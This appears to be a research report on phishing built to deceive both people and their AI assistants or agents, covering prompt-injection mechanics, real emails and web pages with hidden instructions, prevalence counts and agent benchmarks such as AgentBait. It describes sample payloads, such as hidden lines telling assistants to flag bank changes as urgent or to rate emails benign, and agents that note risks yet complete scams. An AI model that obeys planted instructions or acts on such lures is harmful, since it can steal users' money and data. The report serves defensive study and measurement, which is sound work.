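# Attacks on both people and AI agents, and how to detect them

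## How one attack can be aimed at a person and an AI agent together

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends messages under a false identity to obtain money, passwords or access to a computer system. For most of its history, attackers mainly had to deceive a person. Many people now have an AI system that screens, summarises or acts on their messages, so an attacker who targets them has to get past that system or make use of it. A two-target attack is built to deceive both the person and the AI system, either in parallel or one through the other. The lure is the part of the attack that persuades, such as a false invoice or an urgent warning. In this report, an AI system is deceived when its verdict, summary or action serves the attacker, whether or not the system has beliefs.

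An employee in a company's accounts department might receive an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. It contains an invoice for a plausible amount and asks her to send future payments to a new bank account. Further down, the attacker has added a line that her mail program does not display, which tells her AI assistant to present the change of bank details as urgent. The employee sees only the invoice and the request, but her assistant also receives the instruction if it works from the email's underlying text.

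### How an agent reads, reasons and acts

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a system in which a model reads content, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in the company's coding agent. The program puts the user's request into a prompt, the text the model receives, and queries the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a call to a tool. If it calls a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen many times before a message to the user ends the turn, and by then the agent may have made substantial changes. OpenAI points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

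Suppose the employee asks her agent to deal with the morning's invoices. The model requests an inbox search, and the program runs it and adds the emails, including the attacker's, to the prompt. The prompt now contains both the employee's request and the attacker's email, perhaps a few lines apart. The model generates the agent's "reasoning", which is also text, from everything in the prompt so far, and the next tool call depends on that reasoning.

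Developers label the parts of that document with role tags, which mark whether text comes from the system's operator, the user or a tool. The model is supposed to treat tool output as information rather than as instructions, but nothing forces it to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the developer's command separate from the typed text, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them.

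Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) groups prompt injection with SQL injection and buffer overflows because in each, a computer treats data as instructions. David C accepts the resemblance but considers it dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equally complete fix, which he doubts will ever exist.

His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve the candidate for interview, and the model follows the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while doing someone else's task. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "agent hijacking" when the injection causes an agent to take harmful actions.

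Experiments on models' internal activations support this account. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They used identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then wrapped a short conversation about gardening entirely in user tags. Despite the tags, the classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% for reasoning, against 2% for user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The gardening test is a case study of one small open-weight model, and the second result is a correlation. But when the researchers reworded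 one kind of attack text to keep its argument and remove its imitation of a model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style is a cause.

Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are still worth having, but they do not create a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Misreadings do more harm when an agent has tools. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, describe the agent as a deputy that uses the user's privileges. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the EchoLeak vulnerability, in which one email was enough to make Microsoft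 Copilot send out files.

### Filter, summarising assistant, acting agent

The damage depends on where the AI system is between the attacker and the person. An AI filter judges whether a message or page is malicious before a person or an agent uses it, so the attacker only needs the filter to classify the attack as harmless. If the invoice email deceives only the filter, it reaches the inbox but the attacker gets no money.

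An assistant that summarises email influences the decision more directly, because the employee may read its three-line summary of the invoice and never open the email. If the hidden line deceives the assistant, the summary will describe the change of bank details as urgent. The employee will still discover the fraud if she phones the supplier, in which case the attacker has only managed to put some pressure on her.

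If an agent can take actions itself, the attacker may not need the employee at all. An agent with write access to the supplier records can change the account number, and the next payment goes to the attacker. A person will check the change first only if the designers included an approval step, which requires the agent to get a person's consent before it proceeds. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes such steps in a preview of its Edge browser, where the agent pauses if a site seems unrelated to the task or if the context is sensitive, as with banking or health.

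The reverse case is an email that deceives only the employee. The attacker profits if no AI system examined the email, or if one raised a warning and she ignored it. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which needs no hidden text.

An attacker gains more by deceiving both the employee and her AI assistant than by deceiving either alone. She reads a request in the email, then sees her assistant call it urgent, and may take the summary for a second opinion even though both came from the attacker. The same thing can happen at an approval step, where she consents to a change the agent proposes based on a description the attacker shaped.

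### Four forms of two-target attack

The invoice email carries two payloads, a visible lure for the employee and hidden text for the assistant. Each can be crude because it only has to work on one of the two readers. An attacker can also show people and agents different pages. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes web servers that detect a visiting agent and send it a page that looks the same as the one people receive but contains planted instructions.

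In the second form, the same words deceive both a person and an agent. A notice on a hotel site might claim that a booking will lapse within the hour unless the guest enters the card number again. Both a traveller and an agent making the booking could fall for it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving something away. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests six leading models with attacks based on principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in people, such as deference to authority. These attacks also plant instructions, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of a lure that would work on a person.

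One real attack falls between these two forms. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email opens as a colleague's follow-up on restructuring papers, with action items about role descriptions and budgets. Sentences among those items state that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to retrieve employee details and submit them to a "compliance" system. A hurried employee would see nothing odd in it. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails.

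An attacker can also exploit a user's trust in an AI assistant to deceive the user, who sees only the assistant's output. Franklin and colleagues cite an incident report in which invisible text on a page led AI summarisers to repeat commands for installing ransomware as steps for fixing a problem.

The fourth form runs in the opposite direction, with the attacker persuading a person to give hostile content to an agent. A forum post might offer text to paste into a coding assistant to fix a common error, with an instruction to upload private files hidden in the middle. This helps the attacker because pasted text arrives in the user's message and carries the user's authority, whereas text on a web page reaches the agent as tool output, which it should not obey.

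Evidence on the fourth form is indirect. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and types a casual comment on the line below. Every model sometimes incorporated the comment into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Adding a blank line before the comment did not significantly improve any model's results. Markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20, though GPT-5.6 Sol still made the mistake in 11.7% of cases, down from 32.0%. The study involved no attacker, and the models mistook the user's words for pasted text, while an attacker needs the reverse. Still, it shows that models often fail to detect where one source stops and the other begins. Claude Code's chat box in the VS Code editor now marks long pastes for the model, but as Panthi and colleagues observe,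 when someone composes a message elsewhere and pastes it whole, the boundaries between sources within it remain hidden.

### The six categories of "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues classify hostile content by the part of an AI agent's operation that it targets. Their scheme covers far more than attacks aimed at both a person and an agent, and people play different roles in the attacks it describes.

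| Category | Target | Example | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in page code that the browser does not display | A person looking at the page cannot notice the attack |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative or emotional wording that tilts a summary | The same wording may sway a person |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False documents in a knowledge base that the agent searches | Users may receive the false answers |
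| Behavioural control | Action | An email that makes an agent send private data to the attacker | The user's data and permissions are at stake |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A false financial report that sets off mass selling by trading agents | The attack needs no individual victim |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person overseeing the agent | Output that tires a reviewer into approving everything | The person is the final target |

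Only the last category, human-in-the-loop traps, is defined as targeting a person, and it has the least evidence. For content injection, the paper cites measurements such as a study of 280 web pages in which instructions in the page code altered between 15% and 29% of summaries, depending on the model. For human-in-the-loop traps, it cites the ransomware incident and argues that injected agents could insert phishing links into their answers, and it calls the area "largely unexplored". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes a stronger public statement by Franklin, who wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The two statements are compatible, but a proof of concept doesn't establish how often an attack succeeds.

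Franklin also noted that attackers can chain the traps. The invoice email is an example because its hidden line is content injection and the misleading summary that follows is a human-in-the-loop trap. Franklin has no separate category for a person who carries hostile text to the agent, as in the forum example.

### Measuring detection, and attacks with nothing to detect

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. If a detector flags TP attacks and misses FN, and flags FP harmless items and passes TN, then

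TPR = TP / (TP + FN)  and  FPR = FP / (FP + TN).

The true positive rate (TPR) is measured over attacks and the false positive rate (FPR) over harmless emails, so when attacks are rare, even a detector with a low FPR can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails in a week, 10 of them attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 9 attacks and about 100 harmless emails, so about 11 in 12 alarms are false.

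The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker wanted. It reflects the whole system under attack, including its defences, and depends on how success is defined. Franklin and colleagues report that on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's full goal far less often.

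All these figures also depend on who is attacking. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and keeps revising the attack and testing it until a version gets through. A fixed set of test cases does not include that effort. Ye and colleagues cite models that have near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks but that human testers and adaptive attacks defeat almost every time. Blocking known phrases is particularly weak against adaptive attacks because, as David C remarks, an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways.

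Some attacks contain no instruction that could be rephrased. Xu and colleagues distinguish manipulating prompts from manipulating evidence, in which an attacker supplies false facts and the agent acts on them while faithfully following its user's wishes. Franklin and colleagues warn that traps can be "indistinguishable from benign persuasive language". OpenAI reports that systems that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks, because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

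Without the hidden line, the invoice email contains only a supplier's name, an amount and a new account number, which genuine suppliers also send when they change banks. Whether it is fraud depends on who owns the account. A detector cannot determine that from the email alone, but the employee can find out by calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

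## Judging how common these attacks are

Security companies often say that attackers increasingly target AI systems alongside people. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI*, Luke Wescott, a threat detection engineer at the email security company Sublime Security, predicts that attackers will shift from fooling people to fooling "the robots". Testing whether attacks on AI systems are increasing requires four figures: how many messages or pages someone examined, how many of them contained text aimed at an AI system, how that share changed over time, and how often the AI system did what the attacker wanted. Published reports usually give some version of the second figure but seldom the first or third, and reports of real attacks contain almost nothing on the fourth.

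The figures also leave out frauds that rely on false statements alone, because researchers find these attacks by searching for hidden text or for phrases addressed to a model.

### Four phishing emails with text for an AI system

An early example is a phishing email from August 2025. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports an analysis by a researcher called Anurag. The email told its recipient that a password was about to expire and linked to an imitation of the Gmail login page. The link went through a genuine Microsoft address and a captcha that blocked automated scanners. The email's source code also contained prompt-style text telling a model to reason at great length and produce irrelevant perspectives. Anurag thinks the attackers wanted to distract the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious messages. The email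 reached an inbox, but the article attributes that to the sender's authentication results and says only that the text could affect AI tools. The article covers one researcher's analysis of one email and gives no figure for how many people received it.

StrongestLayer, another email security company, found a clearer case a few weeks later. The email, sent on 6 September 2025, claimed to contain an invoice from Booking.com. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, hidden text in the message contained instructions for any language model to classify it as benign, along with a ready-made assessment of the risk as low. These instructions make the purpose hard to dispute. The email also targeted its human recipient with an attachment that exploited a Windows flaw patched in 2022, and the file it downloaded contained another injection.

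It is unknown whether any filter gave that verdict. StrongestLayer's co-founder, Muhammad Rizwan, told SC Media that AI security tools are susceptible to such attacks, though often better protected than ChatGPT. That is a judgement about the technology and doesn't show that this email got past any of them. He also estimated that "tens of millions" of Windows installations may still have the flaw, which is not an estimate of the campaign's size.

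In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) describe the third case, a credential phishing campaign that Sublime Security reported on 25 June 2026. The emails offered a shared document that would supposedly expire on 14 May, with a link that led through a Google address to a page for stealing passwords. Below this was a long blank space, then a short block of text about browser tabs, and then a stolen customer-support conversation that made the email look like ordinary business. Scholten and Filar read the block as an attempt to make an AI scanner overlook the phishing. The attempt failed against Sublime's own AI analyst, which flagged the emails as malicious. Scholten and Filar do not say how many emails the campaign involved.

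Barracuda published the fourth case on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The email gave the human reader a password-protected attachment and its password, a combination that makes the attachment hard for security software to inspect. Hidden text could make the reader's AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email in which hidden text instructed the summarising AI to add a false priority action about a vendor's payment details. The hypothetical email to the accounts department therefore has at least one real counterpart.

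Of the four samples, only Barracuda's was aimed at an assistant that speaks to the victim. The other three were aimed at security tools, according to their analysts. None of the four depended on an agent making a payment or sending files by itself. Scholten and Filar likewise say the attacks they see are familiar phishing campaigns with added adversarial text aimed at the scanner. This may be changing, since Sublime Security's *Attack spotlight* lists a later case, dated 26 October 2026, of invoice fraud with an injection aimed at email agents.

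Four cases over fourteen months do not establish that these attacks are becoming more common. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails, so assistants were already a target near the start of that period. Security companies have also been looking harder for such text, which produces more reports even if attackers do nothing new.

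### A block of browser metadata that may be an accident

Sublime's case depends on the purpose of the block of text about browser tabs. The block opens with a few words about old HTML editors. It then introduces metadata from the user's Edge browser and lists a single open tab, with placeholders for the title and address. It ends with first-person sentences about using this metadata as context and ignoring any embedded instructions, and the last sentence is unfinished.

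Scholten and Filar call the tab list fabricated. They think the attacker disguised the text as system data and wrote it in an AI's voice so that a scanner would mistake it for its own reasoning. This is reasonable, because Ye and colleagues found that models confuse text written in the style of their reasoning with their actual reasoning. Scholten and Filar also say the list might be a tracking token or a marker for a later stage of the attack.

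But the format of the list is genuine. *Copilot and metadata* (2026) is a thread on Microsoft's support forum in which a user asked on 30 May how to stop a list like this from appearing with prompts to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The list quoted there has the same name and four fields as the one in the phishing email, the same kind of placeholder, and the same tab number, −1. A forum moderator replied that Edge sends the list to Copilot before the user's prompt so that Copilot can answer questions about open pages.

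That suggests the text may have got into the email by accident. A phisher who used Copilot in Edge to write or tidy the email's HTML might have copied more than the finished code. The opening words about old HTML editors would make sense as part of a request to a coding assistant, and the first-person sentences could be Copilot's description of its own instructions. An accident would also explain why the text stops mid-sentence and why, unlike the text in the fake Booking.com invoice, it contains no request for a verdict.

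Some details suggest that the block was injected deliberately. It has its own formatting, in small grey type, and sits below the blank space, where a person is unlikely to scroll. According to the moderator, Edge puts the metadata before the user's words, but in the email the remark about HTML editors comes first. An attacker imitating Copilot's input would copy the real format, so the match with Edge is also consistent with a deliberate injection.

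Someone may have pasted the block by accident. This is a plausible but unproven inference from comparing the two sources, and neither source states it. Sublime could investigate by checking whether other emails in the campaign carry the same block, and by running the email through several AI filters with and without it. The second test would show only whether the block has any effect, since an injection can be deliberate and still not work. If it was an accident, the campaign was ordinary phishing aimed at people, and only three email cases remain as evidence.

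### When hidden text is only padding

Scholten and Filar treat the browser-tab email as unusual. They write that almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees tries to trick AI security tools into returning a benign verdict. In the examples Sublime has published, the hidden text often contains no instructions. Sublime's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* shows a cloud-storage scam padded with hidden marketing material, and IT Brew mentions an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel used the same way. The attacker hopes that so much innocent text will lead the filter to judge the whole message harmless.

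Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview. This is one of the few counts for email, but it comes without the number of emails Sublime scanned. He added, "We did not see it work." That remark deserves some weight because Sublime sells protection against the technique and Wescott has little reason to play it down, but it covers only what Sublime could observe.

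The count depends on a broad definition of indirect prompt injection. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection* defines it as hidden text that fools AI analysis into changing a malicious verdict to a benign one, which includes the romance novel. The term more commonly refers to planted instructions, and the novel wouldn't qualify under that definition because it doesn't contain any.

The choice of definition can change a total by orders of magnitude. Barracuda counted emails with hidden harmless text, according to OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). All of these emails might count as prompt injection under Sublime's definition, and few or none under the other. Counts from automatic detection can also mislead. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that Microsoft saw a sharp rise in hits on a signature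 for hidden instructions, but the messages it sampled contained none.

### Searching the public web

Researchers can search public web pages far more easily than private email, so they have better evidence about attacks on web pages. In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a research paper from the same month, also reports a search of Common Crawl. Security companies have described individual sites. In March, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, presented twelve cases in *Fooling AI Agents*. Sewani analysed examples that Forcepoint found in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, and Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* in July.

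| Report | Data and period | Count | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl, 2–3 billion pages a month, November 2025 to February 2026 | Malicious injections up 32%, no totals | Most social media; whether any AI system obeyed |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, published April 2026 | 12,075 verified injections on 9,676 pages | Pages outside the archive, such as those behind logins |
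| Unit 42 | The company's own telemetry, published March 2026 | 12 cases, plus percentages without totals | Pages examined; successful attacks |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's search for trigger phrases, published April 2026 | 10 payloads | Pages examined; visits by agents; victims |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites that the company found, published July 2026 | 2 campaigns | Visits or payments by agents outside its own test |

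Google's researchers began by searching for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and most of the matches were harmless. Research papers and security articles quote the same phrases to explain them. So the researchers used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. The genuine injections came mainly from site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some wanted an AI's summary to include extra context or recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems off the site.

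The malicious category was small, and the attacks in it were crude. Google saw few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. It also found commands for AI assistants to delete their users' files, and considered the one it published unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The 32% rise is for this malicious category, and it is the only measured trend in any of these reports. At that pace, the number of malicious injections would roughly triple in a year. But Google gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the Common Crawl snapshots, which vary between two and three billion pages. That variation alone is enough to produce a 32% difference in a raw count.

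Repetition within sites adds more uncertainty. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* verified injections in Common Crawl from only 285 hosts, with an average of about 34 affected pages per host, and these injections followed 283 templates. One site owner can create dozens of detections by adding a line to the footer of every page. A count of hosts would better indicate how many people are trying this, but Google doesn't publish one.

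The research paper does state how many pages were searched, which gives a rate of about 8 pages with injections per million. Google's findings suggest that many of these are pranks or attempts at promotion. The search probably also missed some injections, because searching for known phrases misses new wording, and a crawler doesn't receive instructions that a server shows only to certain agents. The rate is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular agent, because agents open pages from search results, and an attacker needs only one malicious page if it reaches the top of those results.

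The paper also reports injections on 1,700 hosts found through Censys and 155 found through Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. These searches were used as extra sources of examples, so their results can't be added to the Common Crawl figures to estimate prevalence.

### Pranks, scams and a test on 26 models

Sewani's ten payloads show how much judgments about these attacks depend on the analyst's interpretation. He describes the people behind the payloads as attackers and concludes that criminals are actively using the technique. Yet one payload is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly, and a third is labeled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani suggests that the label is cover in case somebody inspects the code, but it could equally be an accurate description.

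Other payloads would do harm if an agent obeyed them. They include a request for a secret API key, an attempt to delete files, and step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani argues that the exact amount and steps rule out a mere probe. But someone could have written them as a joke, and his report doesn't show whether an agent able to pay ever visited the page.

He also infers from shared wording that several attackers use the same toolkit. They may, but people also copy jokes and popular phrases, and the many repeated templates in Common Crawl suggest that shared wording is normal. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concludes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

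Unit 42's most elaborate case is more clearly criminal and targets both people and machines. A scam page advertises "military glasses" to shoppers with a false discount and invented comments. Its code contains 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page, hidden by several methods in case some fail. Unit 42 first reported the case in December 2025. In a heading, it describes the case as the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but in the text below it says it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system, so anyone who reads only the heading will mistake an attempt for a success.

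The payment scam Zscaler reported also targets both people and AI agents. The attackers built a site that looks like documentation for a Python package and filled it with keywords to rank highly in searches. In off-screen text and metadata meant for search engines, they tell AI agents that buying a $3 developer licence will fix an error. Zscaler found that the page offers the same purchase to human developers who open it in a browser, by card or in cryptocurrency. Anyone who pays in cryptocurrency receives a fake key.

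Zscaler identified ten code repositories on GitHub that lead to similar sites, so this was more than a single experiment. But the evidence that anyone paid is weak. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker had used it in earlier frauds. Zscaler's report identifies no agent or developer who paid.

Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools, no spending limit and no real money, and tested it on the scam with 26 language models. Four of them (15%) made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that the site could cheat some agents, but 15% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of real agents that would pay, because Zscaler didn't choose the models by how many people use them and doesn't report how often it repeated the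 test. Many real agents also have spending limits or need a person's approval to pay.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the false site as authoritative and rank it first. Zscaler asked its 26 models which addresses were trustworthy. When the researchers included the real DeBank site among the pages, no model accepted the imitation. When they left the real site out, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation if it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it if it was the only page supplied. Zscaler describes the two tests as "demonstrating measurable real-world impact", but it ran both in its own test environment.

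Incident databases can present attempted attacks as successful ones. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments and resulted in financial losses, which Zscaler's report does not show. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views, but someone counting the database's entries would still record two successful campaigns.

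### Counts from companies that sell the defences

Sublime, StrongestLayer, Barracuda, Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell protection against the attacks they describe, and several of their reports end by listing the products that block them. These companies have more reason to publish alarming cases than to report that few attacks occurred. Google also sells the AI systems under attack, and it too has an interest in how serious the danger appears and how well its own models seem to resist it.

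Several of the reports name the sites involved, so others can check them, and some sites appear in more than one report. Unit 42 and Sewani both describe the $5,000 PayPal payment. A site that tries to sell running shoes to agents is one of Unit 42's twelve cases and is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected with the payment scam. These overlaps confirm that the sites existed, but they also mean that adding up the companies' cases would count some twice.

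Outsiders cannot check how typical the published cases are. Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the injections in its telemetry aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation, but it does not give the total number of injections. Six, three and two cases out of 21 would give almost exactly those shares, and the total could also be 21,000. Telemetry also depends on who a company's customers are and which phrases it searches for. Adding customers or a detection rule raises the count even if attacks have not become more common.

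These reports can also undercount successful attacks. A security company mostly sees the attacks it detects, and an attack that succeeds against a filter is one the filter passed as harmless. Unit 42 acknowledges that defenders have limited visibility into which techniques succeed, so the lack of confirmed successes in these reports is weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed. For example, if an assistant included an attacker's warning in its summary of an email and the employee acted on it, the company might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and never examine the email's source code.

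Independent counts are scarce. The OECD's database relies on news of the companies' own findings, so its entries don't confirm those findings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* is more useful because its figures come from an archive that anyone can search again, but it covers only web pages. The email reports include nothing comparable, even though email is the easiest way for an attacker to reach a particular person and that person's assistant at once.

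There are good reasons to expect more of these attacks. A survey by the security company Mimecast, cited by IT Brew, found that 55% of organisations use AI to detect threats, up from 46% a year earlier, so attackers have more AI filters to get past. Google expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet published the regular counts of email attacks needed to test them. The large mail providers could do so by reporting each month how many messages per million contained instructions to an AI system, using the same detection rule every month.

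## Testing which deceptions work on agents as well as people

To learn whether agents fall for frauds that rely only on false statements, researchers have to build such frauds or copy real ones, then record what an agent does.

### A task, a lure, a harmful action and a control

Suppose a researcher wants to test an accounts agent on the invoice email without its hidden line. The agent's task is to deal with the morning's invoices. The lure is the supplier's notice of new bank details, and the harmful action is saving the attacker's account number in the supplier records. The researcher can write a new lure or use one that already works on people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests 11 models on phishing emails of the kind that routinely deceive people.

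A high success rate doesn't show that the persuasive wording worked unless the researcher also runs the task without it. If the agent still takes the harmful action, the wording was not the cause. A low success rate needs a control too, because an agent that refuses every change of bank details will avoid this fraud but also fail when a real supplier changes banks. So the researcher should also run the task with a genuine request and check whether the agent completes it.

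Researchers should score each test from a log of the agent's actions, since an agent can express doubts and then go ahead anyway. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on rebuilt scam websites. In 45% of the runs in which an agent went through with the scam, it had first mentioned a risk specific to that site. A researcher who read only the agent's comments could have wrongly concluded that it resisted the scam in many of those runs.

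### AgentBait's five lures and four objectives

Wu, Hong and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, published in January 2026 as *When Bots Take the Bait*. In the attack, which they call AgentBait, the attacker controls something the page displays, such as a pop-up or an extra form field, and uses it to persuade the agent to do something harmful while it carries out the user's task.

The researchers used five types of lure. Trusted entity lures impersonate a bank, a government office or a colleague. Urgency lures set a deadline, social proof lures claim that most other users have already complied, and reward lures promise a prize or discount. The fifth type, context integration, presents the harmful step as the next step in the task. The researchers paired each type with four objectives: getting the agent to grant an unnecessary permission, download an untrusted file, disclose personal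 details such as a home address, or disclose sensitive data such as a card number.

Two variables describe how well the attack fits the situation. Environment consistency (α) compares the lure with facts in the agent's prompt. If the prompt states that the user's PayPal account is in normal standing but the page claims that PayPal has frozen it, α = 0. If a shop is running a promotion and a pop-up urges the visitor to act immediately to secure the purchase, α = 1 because nothing in the prompt contradicts the claim, even though the agent can't confirm it.

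Intention consistency, γ, compares the harmful action with the user's request, and it has three values:

- γ = −1 means that they conflict. The user asks the agent to browse product reviews without disclosing personal data, and the page asks for a home address.
- γ = 0 means that the action looks like part of the task but goes beyond it. The user wants to register for a website membership, and the form asks for a bank card number.
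- γ = +1 means that the action belongs to the task. The user is applying for a job that requires personal details, and the form asks for a national ID number.

When α = 1 and γ = +1, the task requires what the page requests and the agent has no reason to object, so the researchers don't count that combination as an attack. They tested the other five patterns. They combined 20 pairs of lure and objective with the five patterns and five settings (shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email) to make 500 tasks. They ran all 500 on each of five open-source web-agent frameworks, which connect a model to a browser, always with GPT-4o as the model.

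The average attack success rate was 67.5%, and it ranged from 62.6% for the framework Skyvern-AI to 72.0% for LiteWebAgent. It varied more between the patterns:

| | Action conflicts with the task (γ = −1) | Action goes beyond the task (γ = 0) | Action belongs to the task (γ = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure conflicts with known facts (α = 0) | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Lure fits known facts (α = 1) | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not an attack |

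Giving the agent facts that contradicted the lure lowered the attack's success rate by only two or three percentage points. The rate was about 20 points higher when the action the attacker wanted resembled the agent's task. But agents still took the action more than half the time when it conflicted with the user's request, even though some of those requests explicitly forbade it.

Context integration (76.0%) and trusted entity lures (75.8%) had the highest average success rates, and urgency (62.6%) had the lowest. Several combinations exceeded 80%, including trusted entity lures against the framework Agent-E, at 85%. Success rates also varied widely between frameworks. Urgency succeeded 83% of the time against Browser Use but 43% against Skyvern-AI. Both ran GPT-4o, so the difference must come from the software around the model. Among the attack objectives, getting agents to grant permissions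 succeeded most often (80.9%), and getting them to disclose sensitive data succeeded least often (56.4%).

Refusals account for 72.4% of the failed attacks. The rest failed because the agent ran out of time, clicked on things that did nothing or chose the wrong part of the page. The researchers also tested four of the strongest combinations on copies of 26 real websites. The attacks' success rate fell by 12.4%, which they attribute to agents struggling with more complicated pages.

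### How much the persuasion contributed

The 67.5% reflects more than persuasion. AgentBait includes a control for a single task, registering for an online course, in which the form contained no persuasive wording. The attack still succeeded 55.0% of the time. The rate rose to 78.4% when a line presented the extra steps as necessary to complete the registration. It fell to 48.4%, slightly below the control, when the line named a different course.

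So in this task the best wording added 23 points to a rate that was already above half. The percentages for individual frameworks are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests about 12 runs per framework for each version, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But if other tasks behave similarly, much of AgentBait's success comes from agents completing whatever form they encounter. A second experiment suggests that authority has a separate effect. When the researchers removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the trusted entity pages, average success dropped by 14.3%.

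The attack experiment used only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so it provides limited evidence about agents in use now and can't show how susceptibility differs between models. Five frameworks, with their default settings and built-in warnings, did not protect GPT-4o. The paper uses newer models such as GPT-5 only in a defence module that checks the agent's actions, so their scores measure the defence.

### False shops, and what newer models do in them

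AgentBait also left out commercial products. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three 2025 tests of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which can click links and complete tasks by itself.

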